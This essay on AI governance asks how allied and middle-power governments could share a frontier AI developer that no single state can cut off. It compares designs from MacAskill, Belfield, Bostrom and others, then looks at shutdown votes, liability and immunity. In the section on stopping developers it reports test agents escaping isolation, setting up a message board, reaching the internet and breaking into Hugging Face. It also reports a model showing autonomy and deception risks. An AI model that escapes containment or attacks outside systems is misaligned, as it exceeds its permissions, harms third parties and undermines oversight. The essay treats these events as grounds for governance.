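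MacAskill accepts American control because he thinks Washington would reject anything less and that the most likely alternative is American domination without any partners. He mainly wants to give one project enough of a lead to slow down when AI becomes dangerous, and to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Uninterrupted access for customers outside the United States matters less in his plan.

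### Belfield's American-led partnership

In 2024 Belfield proposed a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies. The allies might include Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. They would share the cost and contribute chips, staff and energy, but would have no formal votes. He considered giving each country one vote or weighting votes by contribution, but concluded that either system could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He thinks it more likely that Washington would decide after notifying or consulting the others, who could object or leave. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

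Belfield's main comparison is with the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the United States developed with allies grouped into three tiers by how much they paid. The comparison should worry the allies, because in July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey had paid for its first jets and Turkish companies were making parts for the aircraft, but Turkey did not receive the jets.

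If people in allied countries used the model over the internet, an American order would cut them off the same day. The partnership could instead send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would run the model there and adapt it to local needs. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations, and would have inspectors check that nobody copies the model or gives it dangerous abilities.

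Licensed weights would protect service better than anything else in a design that includes the United States. An ally could use them until its chips failed. If Washington withdrew permission, continued use would breach the licence, but Washington would have to act against the ally directly to stop it. New models would not be protected, because all the training would take place on American soil. In the last stages of the plan, the partnership would also absorb other companies' and countries' projects and might become the only buyer of the best chips.

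Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely American one on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. He considers a joint project without the United States a second-best option, because Japan and South Korea need American protection against China. He thinks the main value of such a project is that the prospect of it might persuade the United States to include its allies properly. MacAskill also lists threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI" as one way to get the United States to negotiate.

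### Shares for everyone

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out a model in which private companies keep developing AI, without a new international organisation. People and governments all over the world buy shares in the companies, and the companies' home government regulates them. Different classes of share might carry one, ten or a thousand votes. Citizens of any country could buy the ordinary shares, but those with more votes could be reserved for people from countries that accept common safety rules. Any one country's holdings might be limited to, say, 20%.

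In a later version, Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", or a model that the status quo partly matches. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 brought the status quo closer to the model, but left the founders with far more power than he would like.

The status quo did not withstand a cut-off in June, although foreigners already owned part of Anthropic. Bostrom wants the United States to promise that it will not nationalise the developer, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. A government could keep all three promises and still cut off every foreign user's access.

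He acknowledges that the host government could block a product, and might restrict sales of the best AI abroad or even at home because of its military uses. He still prefers his model to a secret national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live outside the United States. He argues that property law is older and better tested than any new treaty, that the companies already exist, and that foreign elites who had invested in them would have less reason to start a dangerous rival project.

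Bostrom suggests that the company could gain extra protection by placing data centres and copies of its weights abroad, where another government could seize them if Washington broke its word. A country that seized them might keep a service going for some time if it also had engineers who could run it.

The other protection is a divided kill switch. A group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six governments would have to stop sending them to shut down the machines. This is safer than the switches in MacAskill's plan, because no country could use it alone. But like those switches, it works only as a threat to end the service, and the United States might remove it from machines on its own soil.

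Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one developer or many. Competition between several companies gives customers some protection. In June, for example, Anthropic's users could switch to other developers' models. Customers would have much more protection if the companies were based in different countries, which his model allows. For now the leading companies are all American, and two weeks after the directive OpenAI held back its newest model at the same government's request.

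### The blueprint by Bengio and others

The other main designs leave out the United States. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of what they call AI bridge powers, countries with talent, data and computers but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The blueprint's 29 signatories include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Ranjit Lall, whose research on the independence of international institutions was discussed earlier. They would let the founding members choose the voting rules and the seat, but want managers who can act quickly under the members' supervision.

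The proposed designs also leave open how members would get the model. Members might license it, use a central service or publish the weights, and how well existing service survived a cut-off would depend on which they chose. A central service would depend on its host state, whereas members with their own copies and computers could keep running the model on their own.

A table in the blueprint compares the partnership with buying American or Chinese models, using open ones, and supporting national companies. Only the partnership rates well on quality, independence and cost. But all four options need a great deal of computing power, and an endnote adds, "In practice, this means U.S.-produced GPUs." GPUs are the processors that Nvidia sells for AI. Another endnote says that the plans for European data centres assume continued access to such hardware.

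The blueprint argues for accepting this so that members can concentrate on models instead of trying to end every dependence at once. Making their own chips would take a separate investment. It adds that even a failed attempt would bring home researchers and leave behind useful data and computers.

After the June directive, Sophia Hatz, who co-wrote the blueprint, returned to the question with Rafael Andersson Lipcsey in *Access is Not Safety* (2026). They admit that a partnership "does not produce chips". They put Europe's working AI computers at about a tenth of America's and expect a large gap until at least 2030. New methods of training across several sites would help countries combine their computers, but developers have not yet shown that the most attractive methods work at the largest scale. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey still favour a partnership because its members, unlike customers,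 would have a say in how it trains its models.

According to the blueprint, several governments with different interests would also find it harder to withhold a model from outsiders than one government would. Urenco's export vetoes suggest that this depends on the voting rule. Customers would be much safer if a partnership needed a majority to stop sales than if it needed unanimity to allow them.

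### "CERN for AI" and what the Commission has set up

Plans described as a "CERN for AI" have little in common beyond pooled public money. The best-known, the Brussels plan by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, allows for one to five sites. If there were only one, the host state could stop the service and the training of new models within a day, but with five well-planned sites the developer could lose one host and keep operating. In either case, it would need Washington's permission for its next chips.

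Copying CERN's rule of one vote per state would stop any single member from taking control, but Belfield and Bostrom both doubt that an AI laboratory is comparable to CERN. Belfield points to AI's military value, and Bostrom asks how a laboratory with staff from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, could protect its models from spies.

In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, described a planned network of AI gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI". Gigafactories are large data centres that researchers and companies would use to train their own models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a tender for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. The EU and national governments are offering up to €10 billion, about half of it from the EU, and hope to attract at least €20 billion from investors. The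 original plan was to mobilise €20 billion for gigafactories. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other investments in 2026.

In November 2025 the Commission also started a pilot of about €107 million to give scientists computing power, data and training for using AI in research. Neither programme creates a joint developer, though the gigafactories might eventually supply computers to one.

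### "Airbus for AI"

*Airbus for AI*, by Public AI, a network that promotes AI as public infrastructure, concludes that middle powers are too small to compete separately. It notes that ChatGPT had almost 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while fewer than 4% of people in France used Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral. Airbus is an attractive example because European governments paid for it through years of losses until it caught up with Boeing.

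Airbus has always depended on the United States, though. In December 2016 Iran's national airline ordered 100 Airbus aircraft. Because they contained American parts, Airbus needed licences from the US Treasury to deliver them. It had delivered three when President Trump left the nuclear deal in May 2018, and the Treasury withdrew the licences. So a European company with several governments among its shareholders could not complete a sale that those governments supported. An AI developer would depend even more heavily on American parts.

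Airbus also shows a weakness in dividing work between countries. It assembles most of its wings in Britain, so a British export ban would stop production in France and Germany. A developer that trained its models in one country, tested them in another and ran them in a third would let any of the three stop its work.

### Leicht's company

Leicht wrote his plan in the days after the directive, and it is the only one of these designs that starts from an American cut-off. The EU, Canada and Australia would own a company that worked much like today's American developers, with a small group of respected researchers in charge. Each government would appoint a "project czar" at about ministerial rank, with a staff of experts, to explain the company and the government to each other. The czars would keep out of the technical work. The company would have offices in several cities and data centres in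 several countries, partly to avoid depending on one jurisdiction.

If each of the main data centres had a copy of the model, no single state could quickly stop a service built this way. But getting there would take about two years, and in the meantime the United States could seriously harm the company by withholding rented computers or AI agents. Training new models would depend on Nvidia chips throughout. Leicht accepts this because nobody has reached the frontier without such chips, and he relies on the members' threat to withhold their own supplies.

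He rejects the cheaper idea of a company that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if Washington withholds the best American models, a follower can't see them well enough to imitate them and is of little use. Otherwise, he says, countries should just buy American models.

This leaves out temporary cut-offs like the one in June, when the models were unavailable for nineteen days. A slightly weaker model would have been quite useful for those weeks. But governments could cover such a gap with existing open-weight models and some spare computers, so the objection supports a reserve more than a European follower. Leicht also doubts that anyone will build the full version. "In the real world, none of this will happen," he writes, and he expects governments to negotiate for access instead.

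### The designs compared

The entries are estimates where the designers did not specify the sites or votes. The last row shows what happens if a government buys access without building anything.

| Design | Who could stop existing service | Who could stop new training | What its supporters take for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States; perhaps any founder with a kill switch | The United States, and members may not train elsewhere | Washington will tolerate other countries' switches in its data centres |
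| Open global investment | The developer's home government, at present the United States | The same | A state that respects foreign owners will also serve foreign users |
| Belfield's partnership | The United States, unless allies hold the weights | The United States | The risk of allies leaving will restrain Washington |
| Bengio and others' blueprint | The host, if the service is central; no single state quickly, if members hold copies | The United States, within about one generation of chips | American chips will stay on sale |
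| CERN for AI | The host, if there is only one site | The host of a single site; the United States through chips | American chips will stay on sale to a publicly funded rival |
| Airbus for AI | Any country that does an indispensable part of the work | The same, and the United States through chips | American parts will stay available |
| Leicht's company | No single state quickly, once it has a model | The United States, slowly through chips | The members will carry out their threat if necessary |
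| Negotiated access | The United States, the same day | The United States; the customer trains nothing | Washington will keep its word |

None of the designs protects the training of new models from a US cut-off. Access to existing models is safest where each country has the weights and its own computers to run them on. A country can get both as a junior partner of the United States under Belfield's licences, or as a co-owner of a new developer. The licences would be far cheaper if Washington agreed to them.

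### What governments had done by late 2026

Several governments have funded national projects. Japan's Noetra, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories and, according to Brookings, plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. South Korea funds a competition between groups of companies. Four Korean models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models, but they are still well behind the best American and Chinese ones.

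Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI programme is giving the company Cosine time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer to train a model for banks, defence firms and other sensitive users, with a target of late 2026. FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK's first sovereign frontier AI model* (2026) calls this a frontier model, but Isambard-AI has only about 5,400 Nvidia chips, which is few for frontier training. All three countries depend on American hardware.

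The April deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, two private companies, has come closest to creating a developer that crosses borders. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, treats it as a sign that these countries want alternatives to American and Chinese technology. The combined business has investors, but no treaty protects it from any government.

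Governments acting together have mostly tried to make models built by others safer. In April, Britain said it would work with France, Germany, Canada and others on AI security, and its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said this should not be seen as weakening ties with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

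France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States did not. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) refers to AI that is "widely available to all". The declaration could give governments practice in working together, but it does not commit anyone to build a shared frontier model.

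### Negotiating for access instead

In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, which includes the United States, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Under the scheme, friendly governments and companies would get the best American models on agreed terms. This would cost far less than building a developer, and the partners could start using the models at once.

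Such promises proved weak that same month. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos on 2 June to look for flaws in European software, and lost it ten days later.

Whether a developer is worth the extra money depends largely on how long a cut-off would last. Leicht's project would cost its members about 0.5% of their output each year. If it protected them only from one nineteen-day cut-off each year, it would be worth the price only if losing American models reduced their output by almost a tenth during those days. Nothing like that happened in June. With a 10% chance of a year-long cut-off in any year, the project would pay for itself if such a cut-off reduced that year's output by 5%. A loss that large might be realistic once whole industries run on AI, though countries could reduce it with open-weight models.

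Governments could also ask for more than an account, such as models that run on computers in their own countries, a sealed copy of the weights, or 90 days' notice before any suspension. Notice would be the easiest of these to grant in normal times, but it would have defeated the purpose of the June directive, which was to immediately stop foreign military intelligence from using the models. American officials would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and they would decide what counted as an emergency.

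Access may also depend on what else a country does. On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, US officials announced new initiatives to expand Pax Silica, the American-led group for AI supply chains (Combs 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). The EU joined within days, although France had at first opposed it.

In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling governments that Pax Silica was a commitment and that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined as well as Pax Silica. But Brookings points out that the draft never names China and that its wording is broad enough to cover a project among America's allies. If Washington adopted that position, a government might have to give up its American access years before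 the substitute it was helping to build was ready. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

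## Should any one state be able to stop a frontier developer?

A government that can cut off a model's users can also shut down a dangerous model, and sometimes most people would want it to. In July 2026, a month after the directive against Anthropic, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own). The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate, set up a message board and got onto the internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face ended the attack but could not tell who was behind it. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the source until four days later.

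If such agents were doing serious damage and their American developer could not or would not stop them, the US government could order it to switch them off. The June directive showed that such an order works within hours. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as fairly simple while an AI system is confined to data centres. But a developer built to survive a cut-off would have encrypted copies of its model and spare computers in several countries. If one host country closed its site because the model was dangerous, the other sites would take over the work.

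One government can also usually act faster than a committee of five. Speed matters because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, switching off the original system may not end the danger once other systems and people have acted on its output.

However, governments have barely organised their power to stop a model, which an independent developer would escape. American law does not settle who may order a model to stop, on what evidence, or when it may restart. The June directive relied on export controls, and in July a private company's own defences ended the attack. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that he kept, nobody stopped the system. He also examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping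 in only seven. In June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Immunity and the people harmed

Immunity could also let a treaty organisation avoid liability to people it injured. In 2010 United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. According to the Institute for Justice and Democracy in Haiti, whose lawyers represented the victims, the UN rejected their claims in 2013 as "not receivable" because they involved political and policy matters. The victims sued in New York, but a judge dismissed the case in 2015 because of the UN's immunity, and an appeals court agreed the next year. The UN then accepted a "moral responsibility" (*Ban pledges support to Haiti in overcoming cholera epidemic*, 2016). In HaitiLibre's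 *Last lawsuit against the UN rejected*, a lawyer for the victims later called the UN's compensation fund "near-empty".

CERN has been in a similar position, though nobody was harmed. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, a few people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had good reasons to dismiss this, but no court examined them. A judge in Hawaii threw out one lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) explains that CERN's treaties keep it out of Swiss and French courts and require it only to offer arbitration or something similar, in a form that CERN largely controls.

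States can write narrower immunities, though. ITER, for example, has immunity but must obey French nuclear safety law. An AI developer could keep immunity for its premises and model weights but let victims sue for damages. Letting national courts issue injunctions, which order someone to do something or stop doing it, would be riskier. Johnson describes a 1946 case in which an American appeals court sided with a railway that wanted to stop a coal mine from undermining its line. The court said it would not "gamble with human life". If a court could say the same about an AI model and order every site to close, the court's home state could again cut everyone off.

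### Racing and theft

Another frontier developer would add competition, which encourages companies to hurry and neglect safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes that competition can also push companies to examine one another's systems and publish safety research, and that regulation could temper the race. A middle-power developer would probably have little effect at first, because on Leicht's schedule it would take two years to produce a frontier model. American companies have little reason to hurry because of a rival that far behind.

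The effect would grow if the project succeeded. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinated checkpoints for new capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. A new frontier developer would be another party to any such agreement, and after spending hundreds of billions of dollars to catch up, it might be reluctant to slow down. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey hope that a partnership of democracies would have goals other than winning, such as being trustworthy enough for government use, but concede that this does not make it "safety-leaning by default". The objection seems right to the extent that the members would be paying for a model that is worth having only if it keeps up.

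Adding members and sites could also make the model's weights easier to steal, and no government can recall stolen weights. This risk, too, would be greatest if the project succeeded, because the weights of a model that trailed the best open-weight ones would hardly be worth stealing. Forethought's design for an international project lists weaker security among the possible drawbacks of involving more countries. Merging several developers into one might leave fewer systems to attack, but Forethought argued in an earlier analysis that the merged project would attract more serious attacks and could have more staff and buildings for thieves to target. A joint middle-power developer would not reduce the number of systems to attack, because the American companies would still exist. Running the model at only about five sites and dividing the keys to the stored copies would reduce the risk of theft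 but not remove it.

### Would a treaty be a better use of the effort?

Some AI safety advocates think governments most need a treaty that forbids the most dangerous work and an inspectorate to enforce it, and that a "CERN for AI" distracts them from this. It is easier to persuade voters to support a joint project than a ban. The advocates also say safety suffers mainly from a lack of political will and enforcement, which another laboratory would not provide.

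Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train any model, bans research towards AI far beyond human ability, and tracks AI chips to check compliance. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not exist yet.

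A treaty of that kind depends mainly on Washington and Beijing, and a European developer would not take much of their time. It might take more from Europe's own officials and AI researchers, some of whom the inspectorate would also need. The two projects could also conflict. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers why a country might withdraw from a treaty limiting AI, and gives the example of a state outside the treaty that had been far behind but gets enough chips to train at the permitted limit. He suggests four months' notice of withdrawal, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. A joint developer whose members had not signed could give countries a similar reason to leave. Its founders could avoid this by committing it in advance to any limits and inspections that the American and Chinese companies accepted.

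### Could the project itself become too powerful?

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, consider a more extreme danger. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to reach AGI might gain such an advantage that it became a world government in practice. They argue that this possibility makes it more desirable for several democracies to run such a project together, though they don't claim this would be best overall. In their simplified model, a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to seize control. If four leaders had to conspire, the chance would fall to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

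That calculation assumes that the four leaders' ambitions are unrelated. A reader of the essay warned that failures could happen together, for instance if the same political movement won power in several countries. Forethought's earlier analysis concluded, with much uncertainty, that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good. A monopoly would have less reason to sell its best models, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct. *AI centralization and the One Ring* similarly argues that having several projects would ease much of the concern.

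This objection is serious for MacAskill's design and the older MAGIC proposal, because both would ban outside development. It has much less force against Leicht's company or the blueprint by Bengio and others, which would add a developer without closing any. It also conflicts with the objection about racing, because an extra developer makes the race a little worse but spreads power more widely. A critic therefore has to decide whether racing or concentrated power is the greater danger.

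### The risk of leaving it to one government

If only the United States can stop a frontier model, other countries depend on Washington to recognise a danger and act. The US government might want to keep a risky model running because of its military value. Britain or Japan could ban the model at home but could not shut it down.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say that losing Mythos in June showed Europe's dependency and left it less able to protect its own software. They treat safety as a separate concern, because access to a model does not remove the technology's risks. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 had behaved alarmingly in cyber tests. It said this was the first time it had seen risks around autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A customer can report such behaviour, but a co-owner would have a say in which behaviour training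 rewards.

Countries without a developer still have some influence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that they cannot regulate how companies create models, but their markets and regulations affect how companies deploy those models and what they must demonstrate. This influence depends on a company wanting to sell in those countries, so it would not work on a government that kept its best model for itself.

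### How many states should it take?

One compromise is to let each state ban the model on its own territory, but to require a set number of members to agree before it can be stopped everywhere. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) distinguishes two errors in emergency shutdown systems. In a "dangerous failure", the system does not respond to a real hazard, and in a "spurious trip", it shuts the plant down when there is no hazard. Similarly, requiring more votes makes wrongful stops rarer but makes it more likely that the members fail to stop a real danger.

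Suppose five members vote on whether to stop a model. Each has an 80% chance of voting to stop it if it is really dangerous, and a 10% chance in a false alarm. If any one member can stop it, the chance of a wrongful stop is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all five must agree, the chance that they fail to stop a real danger is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The columns on the left of the table assume that the members judge independently. The columns on the right assume that half the time all five rely on the same intelligence report and vote alike.

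| Votes needed to stop | Real danger not stopped, independent votes | Wrongful stop, independent votes | Real danger not stopped, partly shared judgement | Wrongful stop, partly shared judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 41% | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.9% | 13% | 5% |
| 4 | 26% | 0.05% | 23% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.001% | 44% | 5% |

The best number of votes to require for a stop depends on how bad it is to miss a real danger compared with stopping a model wrongly. Suppose there are nine false alarms for every real danger. If missing a real danger is less than about 0.36 times as bad as a wrongful stop, four or five votes are best. Three votes are best if it is between about 0.36 and 13 times as bad, and two if it is between 13 and about 460 times as bad. Above that, any one member should be able to stop the model.

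People who think AI could cause human extinction would put the figure far above 460. On these assumptions, they should want every member to have a veto, which is close to the power that the developer's founders set out to abolish. But a developer that any of five governments could stop would be wrongly stopped nearly four times for each real danger. Its customers would probably move to other companies, whose models might be just as dangerous. The argument for a veto is therefore much stronger if all frontier developers are under similar control.

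### When members make the same mistake

If the members always voted alike, the number of votes required would make no difference. They would miss 20% of real dangers and wrongly stop the model in 10% of false alarms, just as one member would. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves this for a more general model and tests that model on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, on questions such as whether a claim or a program was correct. Allowing for shared errors changed the best voting threshold in about 41% of cases, but most of the improvement over simple majority voting came from accounting for how serious each kind of error was. Nobody has comparable data for governments.

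Governments may also give way together under pressure. Suppose Washington pushed all five members to stop a harmless model, and each had a 50% chance of agreeing. If stopping the model took three votes, it would go offline half the time. If it took four, it would go offline 19% of the time. Founders who mainly feared American pressure would therefore want to require more votes than founders who mainly feared the model, unless they chose members that depended less on the United States.

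In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a secure component inside each AI chip that runs only permitted work, which a group of states might use to enforce such votes. If the chip needed a signed licence from any one of several states, all of them would have to refuse before it stopped. If new rules needed every state's signature and the old rules expired after three months, one state could refuse to sign until the others met its demands. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules.

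They also expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules, because a group of other states could otherwise write rules that slowed one country's chips. They see some merit in a veto over AI research, as long as existing models can keep running on separate chips. A joint developer could make the same distinction by requiring broad agreement both to train a more powerful model and to withdraw one already in use. This would protect existing service better than development, and a single-member veto over training would deliberately fail the second half of the single-state test.

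Short pauses would reduce the conflict between failing to stop a dangerous model and wrongly stopping a safe one. For example, two of the five members could stop the model for a week, and three could extend the stop. If the members judged independently, they would fail to pause a real danger less than 1% of the time, and a wrongful pause would usually end after a week. Perez notes that current laws contain almost no rules on how a stopped system may restart, so the treaty would need to specify the evidence required for a restart. It would also have to require every host to close its site after a vote, because Aarne and Petrie's chips are still a proposal.

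### What could replace national regulation?

Under a convention on damage caused by space objects, in force since 1972, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. The same applies to an international organisation that has accepted the convention's rules. The injured country claims from the organisation first. If the organisation has not paid an agreed or determined sum within six months, the country can claim from the organisation's member states, each of which is liable for the whole amount. An AI developer's members could accept similar terms. They would then have a financial reason to watch the developer closely, and victims would not have to depend on a voluntary fund as the Haitians did.

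Proving who caused the harm would be harder than with a satellite, because debris usually has an identifiable owner. OpenAI needed four days to trace the July attack to its own agents, even with its own records. The treaty could require the developer to keep such records and give them to a claims tribunal. It could also require insurance, as nuclear liability treaties do for power plants, though insurers would probably cover only a limited sum. The tribunal could be allowed to award money but not to seize chips or weights, so that a claim would not cut off access.

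Outside inspectors would have to do much of what a national regulator does. Perez proposes that operators keep a working way to stop the system at every site, and that supervisors and independent evaluators have an enforceable right to see the evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development, so that the people managing the risks don't also judge how large they are. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents urgently. An AI developer could have the same duty towards all governments, including those outside the project.

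The inspectors could not shut down the developer themselves, but their findings could trigger the members' vote. But if every government relied on the same inspection report, they would all repeat its mistakes, as in the right-hand columns of the table. It would be safer for two teams from different countries to test each model separately and report their results before comparing them.
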